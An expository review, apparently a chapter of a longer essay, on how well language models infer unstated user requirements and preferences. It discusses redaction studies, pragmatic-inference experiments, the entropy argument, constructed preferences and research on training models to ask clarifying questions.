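Each test prompt stated only 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers rotated the selection so that each requirement was stated equally often, which let them compare results when it was stated and when it wasn't. Short programs or a language model checked the output, and in a sample the language model's judgements matched people's 95.6% of the time. The main test used Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering.

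Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, and for 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt reached that threshold. The average rate of meeting unstated requirements was higher than 41.1%, because the 41.1% includes only cases in which a model was almost perfectly reliable.

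The models did best on format requirements, such as opening with a short summary, and reliably met 70.7% of these without being told. They did so for 22.9% of the requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as the weather warning. This fits what Barnett's examples suggested, because almost any reader likes a summary, while a weather warning is useful only on some trips, which the model has to identify.

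o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, which Yang and colleagues give as a 20.2% increase over Llama-3.3-70B. That puts Llama at about 37%. The stronger model did better, as the prediction view expects, but the improvement is modest. The two models also come from different companies with different training, so better prediction may not be the reason.

Model updates are a more direct test, and the results are less encouraging. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o released between May and November 2024, and three versions of Llama 3. Most requirements held steady or improved from one version to the next, but 22.9% of cases got worse. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write product descriptions that a reader could skim, and a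 developer who had relied on the earlier behaviour would have had no warning.

If models met unstated requirements because they were getting better at understanding users, updates should rarely make them miss requirements they used to meet. The losses suggest that at least some of this success came from habits that a developer trained into one version and changed in the next. But the updates were small and a few months apart, so they don't show what happens over several generations, when steady improvement could outweigh these ups and downs.

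Stating every requirement in the prompt did not solve the problem either. When a prompt stated only one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted, such as making a description easy to skim and avoiding special formatting. Others had no clear conflict with the rest but still suffered. For example, GPT-4o became 81.3% worse at using analogies and examples. The researchers then searched for the best subset of requirements to state to Llama. The resulting prompts raised average accuracy by 3.8% with over 40% less text, largely because Llama met many of the omitted requirements anyway.

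This makes the gap harder to measure, because the gap looks smaller than it is when a complete description is so long that the model neglects parts of it. The long list lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points for reasons unrelated to intent.

Yang and colleagues did not test real users, so it isn't clear whether the 41.1% is too high or too low for them. Many developers might share the requirements in the study, and shared requirements should be easier to predict than one clinic owner's preferences. But the researchers found a large share of the requirements by looking for things smaller models had got wrong, which makes the list harder than a random one.

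The models are also old. No one seems to have repeated the study directly on newer ones, but some work from 2026 covers parts of it. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4, a later Anthropic model, failed a coding problem but solved it once it was made less specific. Extra detail can therefore still cause failures, although the count does not show that leaving it out helps overall.

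Models also guess when a request gives them too little information. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) took factual questions and removed the words that identified their subjects. Five models asked for clarification on about a third of the shortened questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. They could often still guess what a question was about, but less often than how often they answered would suggest.

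*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested whether models vary their guesses by having them write ten programs for each underspecified task in a set of basic Python problems. On between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test, all ten programs behaved the same way. Such consistency might be reasonable by itself. If one reading has a 95% chance of being right, a model that guesses in proportion would choose it all ten times in about 60% of cases. But the models often missed the correct reading entirely, and on these problems 25 attempts did not close the difference. In such cases a model has assigned nearly all its probability to a wrong interpretation, and its answers contain no sign of doubt.

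### A speaker whose omissions mean nothing

In Grice's account, listeners assume that the speaker is cooperating. Someone who carelessly leaves things out breaks that assumption, and a listener who keeps making the usual inference will keep misunderstanding them. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models detect when a speaker breaks the assumption.

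In the task, a model follows instructions to build structures out of coloured blocks. Some instructions omit a colour or a number. For example, the speaker asks for a stack of three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to the left of it. Most people would assume these are blue too. Each of two speakers gives 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when this kind of assumption gives the right answer. With Literal Lisa, it gives the right answer for only 4 of the 12. The model sees the correct structure after every attempt, so it can learn what each speaker is like.

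With complete instructions, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all built the right structure more than 95% of the time. With Pia's incomplete instructions, they made the expected inference in 98%, 88.8% and 92.4% of cases, respectively, without being told how to fill in missing details. These results strongly support the prediction view because they show that models can recover unstated intent when a speaker leaves out only what a listener can infer.

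With Lisa, GPT-5.1 still chose the usual reading in 79% of cases, Gemini in 70% and Claude in 92.4%. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's confidence ratings, on a scale of 1 to 4, were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's were 0.28 lower and Claude's only 0.1 lower. So GPT-5.1 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini responded to Lisa's unreliability. Gemini overcorrected, and its confidence stayed low when it moved on from Lisa to Pia.

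Sticking to the usual reading can be reasonable. Some of the people who did the same task also kept to it but became less confident, while others started to guess at random. If Lisa might mean any of several colours, the usual one may still be the best single guess, even if it is right only a third of the time. When what she leaves out gives no clue to what she wants, a builder who has to guess cannot do much better, however well it understands people.

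The researchers therefore ran a second version in which the model could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question deducted 5. If the usual reading is right with probability q, guessing earns 20q − 10 points on average. Asking and then building correctly earns 5, so asking is better when q is below 0.75. With Pia, q is 1, and guessing on all 12 incomplete instructions earns 120 points, against 60 for asking every time. With Lisa, q is one third, so guessing loses 40 points and asking earns 60. Across both speakers, a builder who always guesses the usual reading earns 80 points, and one who always asks earns 120. A builder who knew from the start to guess with Pia and ask Lisa would earn 180.

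None of the models came close to this pattern:

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1's confidence had dropped the most with Lisa, but its replies to her contained no questions. Gemini's replies included questions about nearly every omission, whoever was speaking. In the earlier study with people, participants who asked any questions asked them on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, even though nobody answered. Afterwards, the models' answers described Lisa as leaving out information more often than Pia. The two left out details equally often but differed in whether a listener could recover them.

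The task is artificial, with two speakers, short instructions and a fixed penalty for each question. It still separates two abilities that the prediction argument treats as one. The models were very good at predicting what speakers generally mean when they leave something out, but much worse at using the evidence they were given about a particular speaker. A clinic owner who uses the same assistant every week would want it to learn how he asks for things.

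### A test over several generations

The prediction view is a claim about change over time, but most of these studies tested models from a single period. A better test would give successive generations of models the same redaction test, with the same details hidden and no chance to ask questions. M R and colleagues ran a redaction test without questions on a small model, but a single result can't show a trend.

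The specifications would have to come from people with real projects and stay unpublished, so that later models could not learn them from the web. Each model would also do the task with the full specification, to separate better inference from better execution. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this specification should be split into short parts, so that its length doesn't lower the score. The test should include base models, where developers release them, as well as the finished versions. If only the finished versions improved, the gains would come from later training rather than better prediction.

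It would also matter which details the models recovered. The clinic's booking page might have three hidden details. Two patients must never get the same slot, which almost any clinic would want. New patients get 40 minutes, which a model could work out from an attached calendar. The owner wants Friday afternoons free because he is thinking of closing then, but he hasn't told anyone. Current models probably get the double-booking rule right already. If later models also recovered more details like the 40 minutes, without losing others between versions, that would be good evidence that prediction is narrowing the gap.

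Evidence that prediction could close the gap altogether would have to show that models can also infer details like the Friday afternoons, or that such details are rarely part of what people want. A group of experienced people should therefore take the same test, with the same short requests and no chance to ask questions. If models caught up with them and then stopped improving while users still rejected many of the results, better prediction would have narrowed the gap about as far as it could.

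## The case that the missing information cannot be predicted

If the clinic owner has told nobody that he wants Friday afternoons free, neither a model nor an experienced web designer could work it out from his one-line request. People who doubt that better prediction will close the gap often have this kind of private information in mind. But prediction might also fail because the owner hasn't formed a preference yet. He may only find out whether he wants patients to cancel online when he sees the button. Or several people may have a say in the page and want different things.

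These problems have different remedies. An owner can share private information, but that doesn't help when he has no preference to share. If the staff disagree, even an accurate prediction of what each of them wants might not settle what to build.

### Information only the user has

Suppose that 70% of the people who send a certain request want A and 30% want B, and nothing in the wording tells them apart. A model that sees only the request has to treat them all alike. If it delivers A with probability a, its chance of being right is

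0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

A model is right most often, 70% of the time, if it always delivers A. No model can do better from the request alone, whatever its size or training. A model that guesses in proportion, choosing A 70% of the time, is right 58% of the time, so it could gain 12 percentage points by always delivering A.

The limit falls quickly when a request leaves several details open. With ten independent details, the chance of getting all ten right is at most 3% if people split 70 to 30 on each, and at most 90% if they split 99 to 1. The limit therefore depends heavily on how many of the unstated details nearly everyone agrees on, like the rule against double booking.

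Knowing more about the user raises the limit. Let A be a page where patients book confirmed times and B a form that sends a request to the receptionist. Say that 60% of clinics keep an electronic calendar, and 95% of those want A. The other 40% use a paper diary, and only 32.5% of them want A, which keeps the overall figure at 70%. A model that can see the clinic's files will deliver A to the first group and B to the second, and it will be right with probability

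0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.675 = 0.84

The owner's history can raise the limit further. If he sent back an earlier page because patients had filled his diary without asking, B is a much better guess for him than for the average clinic owner. Extra information can never lower the limit, because a model could always ignore it. The limit is the probability of the most likely intent given the context, averaged over the contexts that come up, so a larger model with the same context has the same limit.

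### The entropy argument

Liu and colleagues use this kind of limit to argue against scaling. In their account, users compress a detailed intent into a few words, and many different intents can produce the same words. The entropy H(intent | context) measures the uncertainty that remains. When a user leaves out a constraint, the context lacks the information needed to determine it, so even a bigger model cannot recover it.

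According to Liu and colleagues, the model then falls back on what it learned in training and answers for an average user. Since developers train on similar collections of text, their models all answer for roughly the same average user. Scaling makes a model fit this average more closely, and Liu and colleagues say this makes the mismatch worse.

The 70/30 example shows that this last step is only partly right. When a model stops guessing in proportion and always delivers A, its overall success rate rises from 58% to 70%. But people who want B used to get it 30% of the time and now never do. Scaling could therefore help users as a whole while making things worse for those with unusual preferences.

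The more important question is whether today's models have reached the limit. A model's average penalty for predicting what a user wants, measured in bits, has two parts:

average penalty = H(intent | context) + D

D is the extra penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Better training can reduce D to zero, but it can't reduce the entropy. Liu and colleagues' argument is about the entropy, but a low score in an experiment could come from either the entropy or D.

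They also point out that weak and strong models lose a similar share of their scores in sharded conversations and attribute this to the shared average user. But models that were all equally bad at handling conversation would show the same pattern.

### A test in which nothing was missing

Liu and colleagues' own experiment separates the two parts well. They ran sharded conversations on four tasks (writing code, querying databases, calling software functions and solving arithmetic problems), five times per problem. To recover what the models lost in these conversations, the researchers added a second model, which read the transcript and rewrote it as a single instruction in the user's voice. The assistant saw only that instruction.

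The rewriter followed a short list of rules. Another model wrote them by comparing failed conversations to the full instructions for the same problems. It used five problems from each task, which the researchers left out of the test. One set of rules required the rewriter to collect every number and relationship the user had given, ignore the assistant's replies, put the facts in a logical order and end with the user's question unchanged.

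| Model | Full instruction | Sharded | Sharded, then rewritten | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

GPT-5.2 recovered about three-quarters of the points it had lost on calls to software functions, rising from 35.6 to 76.2, but only about a third on database queries.

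Liu and colleagues present these results as support for their theory, but the results fit it badly. By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the user has stated every detail, and Laban and colleagues had already shown that splitting an instruction into pieces removes little of its content. The entropy at the end of the conversation is therefore close to zero. The rewriter had the same transcript as the assistant, plus some rules drawn from other problems. Those rules could not have included the fact that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so if the rewriter included that fact in the instruction, it must have come from the transcript.

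So the 20 to 24 points that the models recovered are a loss from misusing information they already had. In the two-part penalty, this loss belongs to D, which better training can reduce. Liu and colleagues nearly say this when they write that the model "usually has access to the raw information" and fails to work out how to apply it. They also tried Mem0, a tool that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5. They took this as evidence that the model had not simply forgotten the facts, and it is also evidence that the facts were available to it.

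A defender of the theory could reply that the rules did add knowledge of how the user talks. For example, one rule Liu and colleagues mention is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it. In their theory, such knowledge comes from the history of a particular user. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users all behave in much the same way. A rule that works for one therefore works for all of them, and a model could learn a general rule like that in training. To show that knowledge of an individual matters, the experiment would have needed users with different habits and a separate set of rules for each.

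The rewriting also removed the assistant's earlier answers, which may explain part of the improvement. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this separately on sharded arithmetic problems. Accuracy partly recovered when they deleted the model's previous answers and left the user's messages unchanged. In some of the cases they inspected, the model had invented a detail in an early turn and carried it through to its final answer. Deleting text can't supply a missing fact, so here too the model had been misusing the information it was given.

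The same test gives more mixed results for systems that look up documents before answering. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), repeating the information from earlier turns nearly eliminated the loss for some systems. For others, much of the loss appeared as soon as the researchers reworded the question as a set of conversational clues, before any conversation took place.

The limit is the only part of the entropy argument that still holds. It applies whenever the user never supplies the missing detail, as in a redaction test without questions, or when the clinic owner types one line and accepts whatever page comes back. Sharded conversations can't show how low the limit is for ordinary requests, because their users eventually supply every detail. The limit can be much higher when background material accompanies the request, as in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered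 Specification*.

The best reply to the claim about private information is that much of what a user knows leaves traces in calendars, files and old corrections, and the user can state the rest if asked. An assistant could then predict much of the missing information if the owner let it read his calendar and email. It would still have to ask about the Friday afternoons, or he would have to mention them, since he has written nothing down about them.

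### Preferences that do not exist yet

Asking the user a question only helps if they know the answer. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is formal, and the user feels that it's wrong but can only suggest "maybe a unique tone?" When the assistant asks what kind, the user doesn't know. A very emotional draft is too much, and a toned-down one is too distant. Several turns later, the user realises that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still personally revealing, a preference they did not have at the start.

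Psychologists have studied a more general form of this problem for decades. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews evidence that, when asked for a preference, people often construct one on the spot rather than report one they already had.

His main example is an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When gamblers had to choose between the bets, they picked each about equally often. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the one with the big prize higher 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other.

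Two sound ways of measuring people's preferences can rank the same options in different orders, which wouldn't happen if preferences worked like body temperature. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the research that found these reversals, including the chance that people behave oddly around psychologists. The reversals remained in experiments they designed to remove those flaws.

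Liu and colleagues' formula assumes that the user has one of the possible intents. If the owner would choose one of two draft booking pages when comparing them but put a higher price on the other, there is no single intent for the formula to identify.

People's answers can still be predicted, however. The experimenters designed their bets to produce reversals, based on the explanation that a question about price draws attention to the sums of money, while a choice draws attention to the chances of winning. When researchers replaced some of the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. A model that had learned such patterns could predict the answer to each way of asking, but better prediction wouldn't settle which answer it should act on.

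Experience seems to make preferences firmer. Slovic reports that two later studies finally eliminated the reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An owner who has used three booking pages and heard the complaints about each probably knows what he wants better than one ordering his first.

People may also become more predictable after a single decision, but arbitrary influences can shape that first decision. *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports six experiments in which arbitrary numbers, some taken from participants' own social security numbers, strongly influenced what people said familiar products were worth. Later valuations were consistent with the first, so the whole pattern looked as if it came from stable preferences. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, some people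 could not tell whether an experience was good or bad even after trying a sample of it. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable before a first decision and largely fixed afterwards.

A user's history is therefore useful evidence for a language model even when the preferences in it had arbitrary origins. But if the model produces the first booking page the owner sees, that page may shape his later choices, as the social security number did. The model would then predict those choices well partly because it had influenced them. Simon et al. (2008) cite a comparison of preferences to the product of architecture more than of archaeology, meaning that they are built more than uncovered.

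The best counterargument is that language models can help people form preferences by showing them options. Kim and colleagues represent a user's intent as a tree that runs from vague wishes to specific ones. Someone who wants a poem about an animal may see a draft about a dog and realise that they want the animal to be a pet, and only later that the pet should be a cat. In their simulation, a user who hasn't yet realised this can't answer "what type of pet?", but can recognise a cat as what they want when shown one.

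Instructing two small models to help users in this way had mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer, and it uncovered fewer intents than before on all three kinds of task. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options instead, and its creative writing score rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Part of this result comes from the simulator's rules, which determine what questions a user can answer.

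Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, a poem or an essay with one of three versions of Qwen3-8B. Of those who used the version trained to offer options, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model. If the groups were of equal size, the difference is one person. The study is more useful as evidence of how people's wishes develop. Only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference, so participants mostly added to what they had already asked for.

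The low number of reversals is encouraging for anyone who hopes to infer intent step by step, since earlier answers mostly stay valid. But the tasks took about 15 minutes and had low stakes. The low number also can't show whether people discovered a preference they were already disposed to have or adopted one because the model offered it. Kim and colleagues draw this distinction and acknowledge that an assistant has more influence in the second case. One participant said the model "anticipated what I was thinking", but people might have that impression in either case.

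Unformed preferences also make the gap hard to define, because no complete description of what the user wants exists when such a task starts. Researchers could instead compare the output with what the user wants at the end, but then a model could narrow the measured gap by steering people towards whatever it produces easily.

### When several people have a say

People who write contracts face many of the same problems as people who write requests. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts have gaps like these because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court couldn't check some terms. Sometimes the parties leave a gap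 on purpose because they expect to know more later. An owner who plans to decide about online cancellations after seeing the page is doing the same.

Contracts work anyway because courts and social norms supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but when one is in her way she walks around it, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes would knock it over.

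A rule against breaking vases would not be enough for a machine that moves boxes. If the boxes contained equipment for trauma patients, nobody would care about a broken vase, unless it was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They propose building systems that predict how a community would judge an action in its context, which they treat as a different problem from learning what one person prefers.

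Their comparison is helpful when the people involved disagree, because norms can settle a question that individual preferences leave open. Suppose three people at the clinic rank three ways of taking bookings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Confirmed times online | Request form | Telephone only |
| Receptionist | Request form | Telephone only | Confirmed times online |
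| Doctor | Telephone only | Confirmed times online | Request form |

Two of the three prefer confirmed times to the request form, two prefer the form to the telephone, and two prefer the telephone to confirmed times. Whichever option the model builds, a majority would prefer another. Even perfect predictions of all three rankings would not determine what "the clinic" wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen for the general point that individual preferences alone do not yield a coherent ranking for the group. Someone therefore has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and the result will go against some people's wishes.

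Groups usually avoid the deadlock by giving someone the authority to decide. Economists who study incomplete contracts treat the choice of that person as a central question, because someone must have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. At the clinic that person is the owner, which a model could easily predict. The law limits his authority, for example over where the page may store the reason for a visit. So the best reply to the problem of disagreement is that a model can learn who decides, and within what limits, from the same kinds of text it learns other norms from.

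This works well where the norms are clear. Barnett observed that GPT-4 usually did what he meant, which suggests that models already supply many of the terms that "everyone knows". But no court or custom would determine that new patients at this clinic get 40 minutes. For details like that, a norm can only supply a default, which is a guess about what most people would accept. Courts also have an advantage over models, because they fill a gap after a dispute has exposed it and both sides have given evidence, while a model usually has to fill it before anyone has noticed it.

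Spelling out more of the contract can also make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who spends less time on creative problem-solving because it is harder to measure. Similarly, an owner who tells an assistant to get as many bookings as possible might receive a page where patients can hardly find the cancel button.

Authority is less clear when a model serves people from different organisations. The developer of a travel assistant may want it to recommend partner hotels, while the customer wants the cheapest room. What each wants may be easy to infer, and the standing prompt may even state the developer's preference. But even a perfect prediction of both preferences would not determine which should prevail, because that is for the company, its customers and the law to decide.

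## The case for training models in conversation with users

The clinic owner could say in a few seconds whether patients should book confirmed times or send a request to the receptionist, but a model that builds the page straight away doesn't ask him. Some researchers blame this on how developers train models. They expect models to learn to ask questions if they are trained in conversation and rewarded based on how the conversation turns out.

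### Why models answer when they could ask

InstructGPT learned from labellers who ranked several replies to the same prompt. Suppose one reply to the clinic owner's request is a finished booking page, and another asks whether patients should pick their own times. The labeller doesn't know what the owner wants, so the page looks complete and the question looks like a delay. The labeller also can't see the better page that the owner's answer would have led to. If labellers usually rank the finished page higher, the reward model learns to give questions low scores, and the language model learns not to ask them.

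Herlihy, Neville and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024). They added that labellers have to guess what someone else wanted, and may like long answers more than the users who have to read them. InstructGPT's labellers also skipped the least clear prompts, which were probably the ones that most needed a clarifying question.

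Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 requests that people had typed to a chatbot. It classified more than 23% as missing an essential fact, which made them difficult to answer well. GPT-4 still answered such requests directly far more often than it responded in any other way.

They then simulated people looking for a film, each with up to four requirements and a request that mentioned only some of them. A recommendation's score was the share of requirements it met. When GPT-4 started with a question, it scored zero on the first turn because it hadn't recommended anything. One turn later, it scored much higher than when it had answered directly, especially for the vaguest requests. A labeller who judges only the first reply would miss this improvement.

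This shows that judging replies one at a time can undervalue questions, but not that such judging caused GPT-4's behaviour. Herlihy and colleagues call that explanation a conjecture, and they did not compare a model before and after preference training. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Shaikh and others that supports it more directly, by linking preference training to fewer follow-up questions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly every omission in Bila and colleagues' block-building task, so current training doesn't always suppress questions when a task invites them.

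An instruction can also change the behaviour. Herlihy and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask about any important missing factors and otherwise answer directly. Its recommendations improved for the vaguest requests, so it already had some ability to ask useful questions. But it often responded to those requests with more than three questions at once. Real users may well give up on a long list of questions, which the test could not show because its simulated users always answered.

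### When a question is worth asking

The theory behind training in conversation is called *assistance games*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2016. A person and a machine work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. *Assistance with large language models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) contrasts this with methods like InstructGPT's, which fix the reward model first. In an assistance game, the machine keeps learning about the goal while it works, and asking a question is one of the actions it can take. A question is useful only if the answer could change what the machine does. Keeping its options open is also useful, because its current guess about the goal may be wrong.

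The theory assumes the person already knows the goal, so it is a better fit for the owner who wants Friday afternoons free than for someone who has to see a draft before forming a preference.

To decide whether to ask, the machine needs the question's value of information. M R and colleagues write it as

V(a | h) = E over answers o of [max over y of E(U(y) | h, a, o)] − max over y of E(U(y) | h)

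Here h is the conversation so far, a is a possible question, o is the user's answer, y is a result the assistant could deliver, U(y) is how much the user values that result, and E denotes expected value. The last term is the highest expected value the assistant can achieve by acting now. The term before it is the highest expected value it can achieve after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The question is worth asking if the difference is greater than the burden of asking.

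Suppose the right booking page is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the time and annoyance of a question subtract 0.1. If the two readings have probabilities of 70% and 30%, the assistant can expect 0.7 if it builds the more likely page and 1 if it first gets a clear answer. Asking therefore adds 0.3, or 0.2 after subtracting the owner's time and annoyance. At 95% and 5%, asking adds only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 it subtracts, so the assistant should guess. With these values, asking makes sense whenever the more likely reading has a probability below 90%.

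The result also depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether the user can answer:

| Situation | Expected value if it builds now | Expected value if it asks | Gain | Worth a cost of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings at 70/30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Readings at 95/5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | No |
| Readings at 95/5, wrong page worth −2 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Readings at 70/30, user can answer one time in four | 0.70 | 0.775 | 0.075 | No |

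The third row is like the case of the receptionist who changed the permanent timetable. Even a small doubt can justify a question when other work will depend on the guess. The question in the last row is about the right thing, but the user usually can't answer it.

The formula measures the value of one question at a time, so it can undervalue a question that leads to a more useful one. More seriously, an assistant doesn't know the true probabilities or what each result is worth to the user. It has to learn either to estimate them or to ask good questions without estimating them explicitly.

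Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained GPT-3 to ask clarifying questions by imitating example dialogues. The training data combined 611 vague factual questions, for which people had written clarifying questions and answers, with 12,311 clear questions and direct answers. The trained model did not ask for clarification on 44.6% of vague questions. Its accuracy on vague questions was 16.1%, compared with 14.0% for a version that could only answer.

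When the researchers cut the clear questions to 611 as well, the model failed to ask for clarification on only 7.1% of vague questions. But it also asked more unnecessary questions, and its final answers became less accurate. How often it asked depended heavily on the mix of training examples, which has nothing to do with how useful an answer would be. To learn when an answer would be useful, a model needs some signal about what happened after it asked.

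### Rewarding what a question leads to

Andukuri and colleagues let a model try different questions and kept the ones that helped. They had the language model Mixtral play a user with one of 110 invented personas, such as the owner of a small bistro who enjoys art and music. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, received only an everyday task and had up to three turns to ask questions. GPT-4 received both the task and the persona and wrote a reference answer.

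For each combination of persona and task, the researchers ran ten conversations and kept whichever one led the original Mistral to give the reference answer the highest probability. They trained the model on these conversations, then repeated the process with the improved version. After two rounds, its answers beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks.

Some of the information the model learned to ask for would have been useful with any user. When the researchers tested the model with answers from the wrong persona, the probability of the reference answer still rose over the rounds of training, though it stayed much lower than with the right persona.

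Training the model only on questions made it worse at answering, so the researchers also trained it on its own answers. When they used GPT-4's reference answers instead, the model began to make things up, probably because those answers relied on facts about the persona that hadn't come up in conversation. The method did not penalize the model for asking questions.

Later in 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, changed the labels to measure the final answers that clarifying questions led to. They used factual questions that people had interpreted in different ways, such as one containing the word "football". For each interpretation, a simulated user answered the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave its final answer. They scored the clarifying question by the share of simulated users who got the answer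 they expected.

If three of five people mean one sport and two mean the other, the best direct answer scores 0.6, while a question that separates the two groups can score 1. Ties went to the direct answer, which discouraged unnecessary questions.

The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in this way and compared them with versions trained on ordinary preferences. The new labels raised F1, which here measures how well the models' answers match those users expected, by 4 to 5%, and made the models about 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask. The gains are small, but they support the argument about single replies better than GPT-4's behaviour does, because the researchers changed how they assigned preferences and compared the results. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one question and used answers a few words long, so they had to consider only one future exchange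 when assigning labels.

*CollabLLM* (2025) extended this to whole conversations. Its reward for a reply is the average score of the simulated conversations that could follow:

reward(reply) = E over future conversations of R(whole conversation | user's goal)

A reply that isn't a question could also earn a high reward, such as a short outline that lets the user object early. According to M R and colleagues, the score combines success at the task with efficiency and engagement. The efficiency part rewards the model for saving the user's time. Engagement is harder to defend as a measure of whether the result matches the user's intent, since someone can enjoy a conversation and still get the wrong result.

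*UserRL* (2025) applied the same idea to a wider range of tasks, with simulated users in eight training environments that include travel planning and puzzles. A model had to learn from example conversations before it could improve much through trial and error. Scoring the whole conversation then worked better than assigning different credit to each turn. This is a little surprising, because the value-of-information formula gives every question its own value, but it is hard to tell from a finished conversation which question made the difference.

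### Questions about software

Software is a harder test, because a short request can leave hundreds of decisions open. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) splits a request for a website into a tree of smaller decisions. The system works through the tree one part at a time, mostly asking the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each part, the system updates the rest of the tree. For example, when a user decided that visitors could do everything on the site as long as their uploads carried a mark, the system changed a branch about managing visitors to one about managing the marks.

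The researchers derived 37 requirements documents from real websites and gave them to simulated users who had little technical knowledge. They measured how many of the requirements appeared in the document the system produced:

| Model | No questions | Free conversation | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

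The paper's headline figure is a 54% improvement for Gemini when it uses the tree instead of free conversation. The improvement over asking no questions is 19%. Two of the three models did worse after a free conversation than with no questions, so talking to the user does not help by itself.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to run the tree, penalizing it for each "don't care" answer. This penalty needs no record of what the user wants, so it could come from real users. The average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536. It reached 0.559 when the researchers also rewarded agreement with the hidden requirements. On the three sections of the document left out of training, the "don't care" penalty alone lowered the average from 0.500 to 0.487, although the average rose slightly when GPT-5 wrote the documents. A model can avoid "don't care" answers by asking about things people have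 opinions on, which may not be the things that matter most.

For software bugs, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) built the reward from a study of which questions help. They removed information from 500 reports of real bugs and gave a sample of the shortened reports to a coding system. It fixed 23.7% of the bugs, down from 43.8% with the full reports. Removing error messages and similar evidence seemed to hurt the most, although the ranking of different kinds of information was uncertain. Asking more questions didn't reliably help, because as the number grew, fewer of them were about things the person reporting the bug could have known.

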